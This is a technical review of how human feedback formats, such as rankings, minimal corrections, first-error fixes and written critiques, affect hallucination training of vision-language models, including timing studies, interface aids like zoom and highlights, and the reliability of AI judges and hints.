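*ViGoR* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used feedback that falls between a ranking and a correction. Fifteen professional annotators went through 15,440 image descriptions by a version of LLaVA and marked the type of error in each faulty sentence. They didn't rewrite anything, so their labels show roughly where an error is but not what the right answer is. They also noted how creative each sentence was, how detailed the whole description was, and what it left out. The work took about three weeks, or around seven minutes per description if the annotators worked full time.

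The researchers first tried photographs of complex scenes from the ADE20K dataset, but found them too demanding for the annotators and switched to simpler ones. They later trained the model on ADE20K photographs anyway, so the reward model had to judge scenes harder than any it had been trained on.

This reward model scores the last sentence of a passage, given the image and the preceding text. The main model wrote five descriptions for each of about 25,600 photographs. For each photograph, the system chose the description with the fewest signs of error, deleted sentences that mentioned objects it judged absent, and fine-tuned the main model on the remaining text. An automatic object detector also contributed to the scores.

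On MME, a test of perception and reasoning about images, the original model scored 960. A version whose reward model had learned from one label per description scored 1,027, and a version with sentence labels scored 1,309. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of sentence-level feedback. The complete system, including the object detector, has exactly the same score of 1,309.3, so the detector may have contributed to the gain. Also, Yan and colleagues did not collect separate judgements of whole descriptions, but derived the single labels from the sentence labels by marking a description as bad if it contained any faulty sentence. If a fifth of sentences are faulty, 83% of eight-sentence descriptions get the same "bad" label whether they contain one error or six, which a human ranking would at least distinguish.

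### Comparisons with the same base model

To remove some of these differences, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues trained one model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, with plain DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of several datasets (*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, 2024). The first score below comes from a version of MMHal-Bench in which the AI judge is given the image. The second measures the quality of open-ended answers, and the third is the share of objects in a photograph that the model's description mentions.

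| Training pairs | Hallucination score (higher is better) | Answer quality | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| Answers ranked by GPT-4V | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| Correct answers and copies with planted errors | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| Human corrections from RLHF-V | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |
| GPT-4V's top-ranked answers and copies with planted errors | 3.33 | 86.7 | 68.7% |

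Human corrections gave the best hallucination score but the lowest answer quality and the fewest objects. However, an AI model produced the rankings in this comparison, and the first three datasets use different images and questions.

The last row is more informative. It uses preferred answers from the ranked dataset but replaces the rejected ones with copies of the preferred answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. This change improved the hallucination score from 3.00 to 3.33, almost as high as with human corrections, and the model did not mention fewer objects. The result is good evidence for the part of the RLHF-V argument that favours small differences between the two responses, and it means people may not have to write the corrections to get this benefit. However, the score on a test of visual reasoning and knowledge fell from 43.2 to 38.0.

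Rankings can work as well as corrections, at least when they compare the model's own current answers and the ranker is reliable. Amirloo and colleagues took the images and questions from RLHF-V but ignored the human corrections. Instead, a larger model ranked new answers that the model being trained wrote during training. The larger model's preferences matched those in the RLHF-V data 94% of the time. The hallucination score was 3.27, practically the same as the 3.26 from training on the full set of corrections. Answer quality was 79.7 instead of 70.6, and the share of objects mentioned was 68.1% instead of 64.3%.

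The same researchers also found a sign that corrections don't remove shallow bias. They trained a reward model on the RLHF-V pairs, and it picked the better response in 86% of new pairs from the same dataset but in only 12% of the pairs with planted errors, far worse than guessing. A person had edited the better response in the RLHF-V pairs, while GPT-4V had edited the worse one in the pairs with planted errors. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to recognise the unedited original. An annotator's phrasing may differ from a model's in ways that are easy to detect, and a reward model that relies on this doesn't need the image.

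*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares losses while keeping the base model and the RLHF-V pairs the same. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers to MMHal-Bench questions contained hallucinations 58% of the time after plain DPO and 60% after the dense variant, a difference of two questions. Plain DPO also did better on AMBER, another hallucination test, scoring 82.1 against 78.5. The dense variant did better on HallusionBench, a test with edited images, but only for the smaller of two LLaVA models. Some of these differences may come from training settings, because the researchers chose their own for plain DPO and copied RLHF-V's for the dense variant. Together with the 84 and 81 responses in the original experiment, these results give little reason to think that extra weight on corrected words matters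 much.

Plain DPO on these pairs hardly changed Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model. Its AMBER score stayed the same, and its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench went from 29% to 28%. Gu and colleagues got the rate down to 19% with the same pairs by using a loss that gives more weight to words whose probability depends on the image. Old corrections of weak models can apparently still improve a better one when training uses a more suitable loss than plain DPO's.

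None of these experiments had the same people both rank and correct the same answers, so they can't separate the effect of the feedback's form from the effects of who gave it and which answers it covered.

### Missed errors and wrong corrections

A correction is easier to check than a ranking. A reviewer who sees "$6" changed to "$8" only has to look at the chalkboard, whereas checking "A is better than B" means going through both answers again. But reviewing the edits won't reveal errors the rater missed in the unchanged text.

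Yu and colleagues call the corrected response factually optimal, but they don't report how many errors their annotators missed. The next table shows what the average of 2.65 corrections would imply at different levels of recall, assuming every correction is right and errors are spread at random.

| Share of errors that raters catch | Errors left per corrected response | Corrected responses with no errors left |
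|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 75% |
| 80% | 0.7 | 52% |
| 65% | 1.4 | 24% |

The students in Ananthram and colleagues' study had a recall of roughly 65%. If RLHF-V's annotators did no better, three quarters of the "preferred" responses would still contain an error.

Errors that raters miss may do less harm in DPO than one would expect. Suppose a rater corrects the colour of a jacket but misses the wrong price of the soup. Both the preferred and the rejected response then say "$6", so the price largely cancels out of the loss, and the model learns neither to write "$6" nor to avoid it. If raters regularly overlook wrong counts, training will reduce other errors but not the wrong counts, and the remaining errors will be harder for the next group of raters to find.

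In a ranking, an error that nobody noticed often appears in only one of the two answers. If raters prefer that answer, training can make the error more likely. Ranking a model's own answers also does little to correct mistakes the model makes nearly every time. If a model misreads a sign in 90% of its answers, 81% of pairs contain the mistake in both answers and only 18% contain it in just one. The model can learn about the mistake only from rankings of that 18%. A rater who corrects the answers can fix the mistake wherever it occurs.

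Wrong corrections are probably worse for DPO than missed errors. If a rater misreads the chalkboard and changes a correct "$8" to "$6", DPO trains the model to prefer the wrong figure, and the dense variant gives that edit five times the normal weight. A reviewer can catch this mistake by looking only at the edits. A project with a limited budget for quality control could therefore reasonably spend it on checking edits, although this won't find missed errors.

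Missed errors matter more if a project also fine-tunes the model to reproduce the corrected text. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, recommend this step because they think DPO learns poorly from text the model would almost never write. DPO gives a pair less weight in its updates as training makes the corrected response more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose the probability of a corrected response rises from one in a billion to one in a million. If β is 0.5 and the probability of the rejected response stays the same, the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.03, although the model still almost never writes the correction.

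Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V make minimal corrections to a model's answers, fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers, and then used DPO. With 4,800 examples, their method produced fewer hallucinations than the best earlier method did with 16,000. But fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the corrected answer, including any error that GPT-4V missed. The same would happen with errors that human correctors missed.

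*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred response matters a lot, while the choice of the rejected one often matters less. The argument that missed errors largely cancel applies only to pairs that share most of their text. Two separately written answers don't, so this finding doesn't contradict the argument, although it may seem to.

*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on faulty corrections. The researchers started with 8,386 published pairs, each made up of a faulty response and an AI system's rewrite of it. They note that a rewrite can keep the original error, add a new one or lose useful content. Two AI judges checked each pair, and a pair passed if either judge approved it. The judges rejected 568 pairs (7%) when given only written criteria and 1,254 (15%) when also given two examples. Another model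 tried to repair the rejected responses, and the researchers dropped those that still failed.

The cleaning made little difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave responses with hallucinations to 35.9% of AMBER's prompts before training, 25.2% after plain DPO on all the pairs, and 25.5% and 26.9% after training on the two cleaned sets. On Object HalBench, one cleaned set did slightly better than the full set (36.0% against 37.7%) and the other did worse (40.3%). The versions with cleaned data also used a loss that took the severity of errors into account, so the effect of cleaning is uncertain. No person audited the judges' decisions, so it is also unclear how many bad pairs they let through. Still, the result fits the view that DPO tolerates some errors in the preferred text.

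### Omissions

A rater who rewrites only faulty words doesn't fix a caption's omissions. If the caption doesn't mention the smoke coming from an upstairs window, neither the preferred nor the rejected response will mention it, so the pair doesn't teach the model to do so. Corrections may even make descriptions less complete, because the quickest way to fix a doubtful claim is to delete it, and a model trained on many deletions may learn to say less. This could explain why LLaVA 1.6 mentioned fewer objects after training on the RLHF-V corrections, although it could also be because those responses are short.

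Hallucination tests hardly penalise answers that leave things out. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. On Object HalBench, 12.2% of RLHF-V's responses and 13.6% of GPT-4V's contained invented objects, but GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response. In experiments by Alqahtani and colleagues, every training method reduced the share of an image's content that descriptions covered, from 51.7% to about 50%, a small loss compared with the drop in hallucinations.

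ViGoR's annotators did note what was missing, but the system chose descriptions mainly by their errors. GPT-4V ranked the outputs of four versions of the model from 1 (best) to 4. For detail, the version trained only with human feedback had an average rank of 2.96, close to the original model's rank of about 3.0, which is implied by the figures for the other versions. The difference was larger for hallucinations, where the trained version averaged 2.48 and the original about 3.3.

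In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), the preferred response in each training pair is the one with fewer inconsistencies, regardless of how much it covers. The researchers tried adding a coverage requirement but dropped it because it removed 53% of the pairs and led to more hallucinations. The loss of training pairs may partly explain that increase.

Raters could instead add the missing details themselves, but a model can't always see what they see. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its responses with an error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above the share before it was trained on any corrections. They concluded that training text should match what the model can perceive. By that reasoning, raters would add the smoke if it is plain to see, but perhaps not the lettering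 on a distant sign, which the model might only learn to guess.

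## Timed comparisons of ranking, editing and critique

Students in a study by Ananthram and colleagues took more than three times as long to mark the faults in one description as to compare two. Raters can also edit a response until it is acceptable, fix its first error and let the model write the rest, or explain what is wrong and have a model rewrite it.

### Ranking, editing and fixing the first error

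Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed three professional annotators using three formats on 21 requests to describe an image. For ranking, annotators put four model responses in order and noted whether the best one was good enough to train on. For editing, they rewrote a single response until it was good enough. In the third format, they looked for the first wrong token and clicked on one of the model's 20 most likely alternatives or typed their own. The software deleted everything after that point, and the model continued from the corrected text. Annotators repeated this until they were satisfied.

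The researchers rotated the formats in a Latin square. Each annotator used each format on seven prompts, each prompt appeared once in every format, and nobody saw the same prompt twice. This kept a fast annotator or an easy group of prompts from giving one format an advantage.

| | Ranking four responses | Editing one response | Fixing the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
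| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Workload (0 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Prompts with an acceptable response | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity (the model's own responses: 1.17) | 1.16 | 1.60 | 1.18 |

The median time for ranking was half that for editing, but the means were almost equal because annotators had to read four long responses on hard prompts. A project has to pay for that time too. Ranking also produced an acceptable response for only 11 of the 21 prompts, so the mean time per acceptable response was about 22 minutes for ranking, 12 for editing and 9 for fixing the first error.

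Ranking works better than editing for projects that need only preference pairs. Ranking four responses produces six pairs, at about two minutes per pair, while editing produces one pair in 12 minutes. Fixing the first error produced 7.4 pairs per prompt, or one every 70 seconds, because the software saves every intermediate version.

Editing is slow partly because errors recur. If a caption says that three women sit outside the bakery and later describes the third woman's hat and coffee, an editor has to find and remove each mention. If the software instead deletes everything after a correction and the model continues from there, changing "three" to "two" will usually produce a continuation that describes only two women. But this also deletes correct sentences, and their replacements may contain new mistakes. Annotators also don't have to reread the text before the correction, so any error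 they missed there stays, and the model may build on it.

### Why edited text can be harder to learn from

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. Editing raised perplexity by 36%, which makes an edited response of 200 tokens about 10²⁷ times less likely under the model than one of its own. About nine words that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance would be enough to cause this, without a complete rewrite.

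Yang, Luo and colleagues argued that DPO may learn poorly from text the model was unlikely to write itself. Its penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour grows without limit as the original probability of a response approaches zero. They include RLHF-V's human corrections in this category, although those corrections did reduce errors. A model may need more training to learn from edited text, and it may pick up the annotator's phrasing along with the facts.

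A text can have low perplexity and still be inaccurate. The ranked responses had the lowest perplexity because nobody had changed them, yet almost half of the top-ranked ones were not good enough. The advantage of staying close to a model's own text is also smaller when a project uses the data to train a different model. Yang, Liu and colleagues ran no training experiments, so the benefit is still a prediction.

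### How far to trust the onPanda results

The comparison used only 21 prompts, and each format ran on different software. The onPanda program coloured words by the probability the model had assigned them, which one annotator said made errors quicker to find. Some of the time saved may come from the program rather than the format. The workload scores come from the same three annotators, who work for the company that developed onPanda, although none of them built it.

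GPT-5.5 judged the quality of the final responses. Responses from onPanda won 28 of their 42 comparisons, edited responses won 23 and top-ranked responses won 12. Human evaluators preferred the onPanda response to the edited one in 54.8% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Nobody counted the visual errors that remained. The 100% in the table only means that annotators kept working until they were satisfied, which they could be even if they had overlooked half of the errors. Another test, in which four annotators independently corrected the same 21 responses, gives some idea of how much they overlook. In pairwise comparisons, annotators made their first correction at the same token 31% of the time and within four tokens of each other 44% of the time.

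Suppose that a response contains many errors, that annotators correct only errors, and that each catches any given error with probability p. Two annotators then start at the same error with probability

p² / (1 − (1 − p)²) = p / (2 − p)

Agreement of 44% would mean each annotator catches about 62% of the errors, and agreement of 31% would mean about 47%. The true share is higher if some disagreements were about taste, and lower if annotators tend to miss the same errors. This is a very rough estimate, but it gives little reason to think the format makes people catch nearly every error.

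The company's logs from everyday work cover 25,596 sessions with images. The median session took 1.65 minutes and the mean was 8.3 minutes, so a small share of sessions used most of the hours. Annotators accepted 49% of responses without correction, but the logs don't show which of these they checked carefully. A quarter of sessions took less than 40 seconds, which is enough time to check a short answer but not to compare a 200-token description with a picture claim by claim.

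### From yes-or-no answers to free text

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) had many more participants but did not test ranking. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, they analysed the work of 136 people who checked up to 100 one-sentence descriptions of short video clips within 30 minutes. Half of the descriptions contained planted errors. Each person used one format throughout, either answering yes or no, marking wrong words, replacing them, or writing free text.

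Yes-or-no answers were quickest, followed by marking. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between them overall. People sped up in every format. Free text had the highest quality scores at first, but in the last quarter of the session its scores fell below those for marking and replacing words. By then, people writing free text were also working faster than those replacing words, so they had probably started to put in less effort.

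The quality scores give the share of a sentence's parts, such as the action or the place, that a participant handled correctly, plus credit for added details. They don't measure recall. Someone who marks nothing in a four-part sentence with one error scores 0.75, but someone who answers "yes" to the same sentence scores 0. The researchers excluded 13 people whose average score was below 0.6.

Models trained on free text did best, but the test used only 10 clips. The test prompts also included the participant's feedback, so a model could often get the answer from that feedback without using the video.

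### Writing a critique and checking the rewrite

In CHAI, the method in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, people leave nearly all of the caption writing to a model:

1. Trained annotators label details that captions often miss, such as camera shake.
2. A model drafts a caption from the video and these labels.
3. An annotator writes a critique that says what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
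4. The model rewrites the caption.
5. The annotator checks the result and revises the critique if necessary.

A reviewer then checks the critique and the final caption. The work covers five topics separately, from the people in the clip to the camera movement. Claims about position were the hardest. They had the worst drafts and went through the most rounds of revision.

Captioning with CHAI took an average of 15 minutes per video, even though the clips last only about six seconds. Untrained crowdworkers took the same time to write captions from scratch, but their captions averaged 110 words, compared with 405 for CHAI's. On a five-point scale of accuracy and coverage, the crowdworkers' captions scored 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the final captions 5.0.

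These figures don't isolate the effect of the critiques. CHAI's annotators had detailed guidelines and 1.5 to 3 months of paid training, and the 15 minutes probably exclude the labelling in the first step. The project's own annotators gave the perfect score. If they rated about 20 captions, as they did for other datasets, up to 14% of all captions could still contain a fault they would have noticed.

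It is also unclear whether critique is quicker than editing the same draft by hand, because the published times compare it only with writing from scratch. The critiques for each video total 222 words on average, over half the length of the finished caption. Replacing a single wrong colour word would surely be faster than writing a critique of it.

To find out what makes a critique useful, the researchers used language models to damage the human critiques in three ways. They removed the fix ("the man is not wearing white" without saying he wears black), removed one of the corrections, or inserted a false one. They then trained the same model on each version. The caption score below measures how many short phrases a caption shares with the reference. The last column shows how often the model recognised the better of two captions, where guessing would give 50%.

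| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Better caption recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None, only finished captions | 12.0 | 51% |
| Human, after the reviewer's check | 18.2 | 90% |
| Human, before that check | 14.8 | 73% |
| Fix removed | 13.4 | 67% |
| One correction removed | 12.5 | 57% |
| False point inserted | 12.1 | 47% |
| Written by Gemini-2.5-Pro with the video | 12.7 | 62% |

Critiques with false points improved the captions no more than having no critiques. Leaving out corrections was almost as harmful. When a critique contained only one point, the researchers replaced it with a statement that the caption was accurate, as if a rater had approved a faulty caption. Errors that raters miss may largely cancel out in DPO, but here the model learns directly to approve them. The reviewer's check accounts for more than half of the gain in the caption score, so the first annotators'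 critiques probably needed a lot of correction.

People who critique a model's answer often point out an error without correcting it, unless the next step requires the correction. About 90% of the critiques in MM-RLHF, an earlier collection of feedback on answers about videos, left out the correction. CHAI's annotators can't easily leave it out, because the model needs it to rewrite the caption.

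### How well people agree on the better caption

For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first had annotators score detailed captions from 1 to 5, but the scores were too inconsistent, so the researchers switched to pairwise ranking. They collected 6,522 judgements, which took an average of 142 seconds each. When different annotators judged the same 400 pairs, they agreed 78% of the time. If both captions in a pair were equally likely to win, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56, similar to the alpha of 0.51 for the rankings by Ananthram and colleagues' students.

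Agreement depends heavily on how different the captions are. With ties counted as a third possible answer, annotators agreed on 81% of pairs from models of very different quality but only 62% of pairs from the most similar models. A rule that always picks the longer caption matched people's choices on 67% of the easiest pairs and 52% of the closest ones. For the closest pairs, a second person's choice therefore predicted the first person's only 10 percentage points better than caption length did.

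Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different views about which parts of an image matter rather than to mistakes. That is plausible, since their guidelines asked annotators to consider both how accurate a caption is and how much it covers. But it also means a vote for one caption is weak evidence that it contains fewer errors.

Other studies also suggest that people agree more when they compare than when they score, but the evidence is not clear. In *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (2021), kappa on two sets of sound recordings was 0.18 and 0.23 for scores, and 0.48 and 0.33 for comparisons. But the researchers had removed pairs that were too similar, and some of the remaining pairs included a description of a different recording. Scores can also be consistent. In *GroundCap* (2025), alpha for overall quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.82, depending on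 which captions people scored.

Annotators who start from the same draft can agree more without producing better labels. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* describes a pilot study in which 18 annotators labelled events in videos with and without machine-made suggestions. The suggestions cut the mean time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with each other, but their labels matched a human consensus about as well as they did without suggestions.

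### Which format suits which output

Pairwise ranking is the quickest way to find out which of two models writes better captions. A single vote is unreliable, but a project can collect hundreds. This will average out random disagreements, but it won't correct for a preference for longer captions that the voters share.

Fixing the first error and letting the model continue looks like the best way so far to get training text from a model that makes few errors, although the evidence comes from only 21 prompts. The advantage shrinks when errors are frequent, because the annotator has to stop and read a new continuation after each fix.

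Editing only the faulty words is the most exact format and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. This matters for benchmark answers and for documents such as invoices, where a newly generated continuation could change a figure that someone has already checked.

Critiques make the most sense for long captions that leave out a lot, especially video captions. An annotator can write that the camera tilts down as the diver falls, and the model will add this to the right sentence. Someone then has to recheck the whole caption, because the model may also have changed a correct sentence.

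## Interface trials: zoom, highlighting, side-by-side views and AI hints

Whether raters rank, edit or critique, they first have to find the evidence for each claim and check the claim against it. Software can shorten this work by enlarging a sign, marking a region or pointing out words that may be wrong. These aids help if they make claims easier to check, but raters may catch fewer errors than they would without them if the aids only make claims look better supported.

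### When people bother to check

Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour, 5% of claims are wrong, and the project pays a 10-cent bonus for each error caught. Checking a claim then earns the rater half a cent on average, as much as 1.2 seconds of regular work. A rater who thought only about money would check claims that take one second and skip those that take ten. The ten-second checks would become worth doing if they were cut to one second or if the bonus rose to a dollar.

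*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of reasoning in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

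Drawing the AI's path on the maze made no clear difference on small or medium-sized mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide. If the published estimate is on the usual logarithmic scale, the odds of accepting a wrong exit there fell to about a sixth. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right" was no better than giving no path. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

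In an exploratory study, the AI's path turned blue after the point where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but each saw only three wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 7%. A bigger limitation is that software can colour a mistake only if it has already located it. Even without the colour, every wrong path in these studies visibly crossed a wall. When a vision-language model misreads a price, the caption contains no sign of the error that is as obvious.

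*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. It compares 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where explanations allowed verification, including the mazes, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear benefit of this kind. Three of those 24 involved classifying images, and two of the three showed people maps of the pixels that had influenced the AI. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

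### Zoom and single claims

Zoom makes it easy to check details that are otherwise too small for a rater to make out. Suppose a rater views a photograph 4,000 pixels wide in a window 1,000 pixels wide. Letters 20 pixels tall shrink to 5 pixels, too small to read reliably. They are legible at full resolution, but the window then shows only a sixteenth of the picture. The rater would need at least 16 views to confirm that there are no bicycles in the street, and might never get to the left edge. A small overview that marks the parts already enlarged would help, since people remember poorly where they have looked.

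Zoom helps less when raters look at an error but misjudge it. In the chest X-ray study that Wu and Wolfe describe, clinicians looked at most of the nodules they missed but misjudged them.

Another aid splits a caption into single claims and asks the rater about each in turn, which makes it harder to approve a sentence after checking only half of it. But it also gives the rater more decisions to make. If reading a claim and clicking take three seconds, a caption with 100 claims takes five minutes, not counting time spent looking at the picture.

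Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose a caption says that a woman in a brown jacket is holding a cup, but the woman holding it is actually in red. If software splits this into "a woman is wearing a brown jacket" and "a woman is holding a cup", both claims are true. The rater can catch the error only if the software keeps the jacket and the cup in the same claim.

### Boxes and highlights

A box that links a phrase to part of the image saves the rater from searching for it, if the box is in the right place. In a small study in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), people judged that 73% of the regions a model marked were the ones it was describing. At that rate, about five of 20 boxes would send the rater to the wrong place, though newer models may do better. Ten participants rated the marked regions' helpfulness at 3.8 out of 5 when the region was right and 2.3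 when it was wrong. These ratings are opinions and don't show whether the boxes made anyone faster or more accurate.

A correct box is also weak evidence that the model's claim is correct. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tested models on pictures with many objects. Even when a model had picked out the right region, it answered the question correctly only 35 to 53% of the time. A rater who sees a box around a jacket may take it as confirmation of the model's claim that the jacket is red, but the box only shows which jacket the claim is about.

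A box can prove that something, such as a bicycle, is in the picture, but not that it is absent. Boxes can also draw attention away from the rest of the picture, which may be why people with AI help in Matzen and colleagues' letter search did worse than those without it when the AI missed a target.

The most informative trial of highlighting used text. In *HoT* (2025), a model marks the key facts in a question and the matching facts in its answer. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic problems and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without. The last three rows below apply the results to a batch of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong.

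| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 s | 47 s |
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72% | 55% |
| Time for 1,000 answers | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |
| Errors missed, of 50 | 14 | 23 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 950 | 201 | 147 |

*HoT* argues that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. In this batch, overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 83%, but the number of missed errors would also rise by almost two thirds. Judging by how much individual students varied, chance could easily explain the improvement on correct answers, but probably not the drop in errors caught.

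Highlights in scanned documents could mislead raters in the same way. If software marks the total on an invoice, a rater can quickly see that the digits match the caption but may overlook the unmarked column heading, which shows that the amounts are in thousands. Highlighting everything the claim depends on, including headings, units and footnotes, would be safer but would save less time.

### Side-by-side views and timestamps

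Side-by-side views seem to help raters modestly. When a scan appears next to its transcription, a rater doesn't have to remember one while looking at the other. Showing two versions of a caption together and marking where they differ should help even more, because the rater can see which words to check. But bolding the differing words had little effect for wrong nouns in *VALSE*, and the radiologists in *RadMatch* missed errors even with the correct report in front of them. Errors that both versions share also go unmarked.

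A timestamp shows people which part of a recording to check, as a box does in a picture. It saves the most time when the video is long and the event is short. The player should start a few seconds before the timestamp, because even careful annotators can differ by about a second on when an action begins. The linked moment can still look convincing when something earlier or later in the recording makes the claim false.

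### AI critiques and marked words

Software can also suggest what is wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading.

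People who saw the model's critiques reported about 150 flaws for every 100 that unaided people found. About 100 of the 150 came straight from the model, and only about 50 came from people's own reading. They may have skipped flaws that the model had already listed, but they may also have read less carefully.

With images, the most impressive figure comes from TLDR, a reward model from 2025 that scores every token of a caption for whether the image supports it. Its developers had three annotators correct machine-written captions and time themselves. Annotators took 111 seconds per caption when they got only a verdict on the whole caption, and 33 seconds when TLDR marked the suspicious words. All three were more than three times as fast. (Unlike the word shading in onPanda, TLDR's marks come from a separate model.)

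The annotators cross-checked the corrected captions, but the developers did not compare how many errors remained in the two sets. Thirty-three seconds is hardly enough to check every claim in a dense caption, so the annotators probably focused on the marked words. Doing so is safe only if TLDR marks nearly every error.

TLDR learned from planted errors and probably misses most natural ones, as the much newer models in DetailVerifyBench did. In a test with 800 images, TLDR flagged only 0.23% of GPT-4o's sentences, while the annotators of HalDec-Bench found errors in 8.2% of GPT-4o's sentences. The two projects used different images and prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 35-fold difference.

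When TLDR does mark something, the marks seem useful. It flagged 25 captions by GPT-4V, a model from 2023. GPT-4V improved 12 of these captions when the suspicious words were marked, compared with 2 without the marks.

### How reliable model checkers are

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built the FOCUS benchmark to test models as judges. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 600 questions about images, then altered its answers in specified ways, such as saying that a book was on top of a table instead of under it. Annotators discarded changes that were too obvious and set aside harmless ones, such as paraphrases. Four models, including Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the original and altered answers. The table gives the range across the four.

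| How the model judges | Errors that didn't affect the verdict | Harmless changes that didn't affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scores one answer | 32–44% | 43–50% |
| Scores one answer on separate criteria | 25–33% | 26–43% |
| Picks the better of two answers | 13–23% | 13–18% |
| Picks the better of two on separate criteria | 12–16% | 12–22% |
| Scores an answer with the original as a reference | 15–22% | 17–26% |

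A good judge would have low numbers in the first column and high ones in the second. (FOCUS also tests judgements of generated images, and there the share of missed faults exceeded 50% in some cases.)

Khan and colleagues recommend comparing pairs because models miss the fewest errors that way. But the second column weakens the case. Models that compared answers on separate criteria preferred the original to a version with an error 84 to 88% of the time, but they also preferred it to a harmless rewording 78 to 88% of the time. Much of their apparent skill at spotting errors may therefore be a preference for unedited text. Annotators may have labelled some slightly worse rewordings harmless, which would make the models look worse at telling errors from harmless changes than they are. Still, a rater who learns that a model prefers caption A shouldn't conclude that caption B contains an error.

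The models sometimes described an error in their written reasons without lowering the score, so a rater would catch slightly more errors by reading the reasons than from the score alone. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently help.

Newer models also make mistakes on simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, though, they got only 86% of the groups of closely related questions entirely right, meaning every question in the group on every repeated try.

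Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than for ordinary questions. Models had improved significantly on the test in the preceding six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

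Many of the five best models' failures were lapses, since these models got at least one right answer in every group of related questions. A project could therefore have a model check the same claim several times and send raters the claims on which its verdicts differ. This would miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

### When a person and a model together do better

With AI hints on the screen, a rater's recall is

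recall = share of errors the model flags × share of those flags the rater confirms + share it doesn't flag × rater's recall on those

Suppose a rater working alone catches 70% of errors and would confirm 90% of the model's correct flags. For the two together to beat both the rater alone and the model alone, the rater has to catch more than the following share of the errors that the model leaves unmarked:

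| Share of errors the model flags | Recall the rater needs on the rest |
|---|---|
| 12% | 67% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 75% | 30% |

If a model finds 12% of errors, which is typical of the leading models in DetailVerifyBench, its hints do harm once the rater's recall on unmarked text falls from 70% to below 67%. Much larger drops are possible, since the British mammogram readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 points on cancers that their AI had missed. False alarms also create extra work, because the rater has to check those flags too.

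A rater can avoid this by checking the caption before seeing the hints, and so still catch 70% of the errors unaided. A model that then flags 40% of the remaining errors would raise the total to about 81%, again assuming that the rater confirms 90% of the correct flags. If the same hints come first and the rater catches 60% of the unmarked errors, the total is 72%. In practice, the gain from late hints would be smaller, because the errors a rater misses are often hard for models too.

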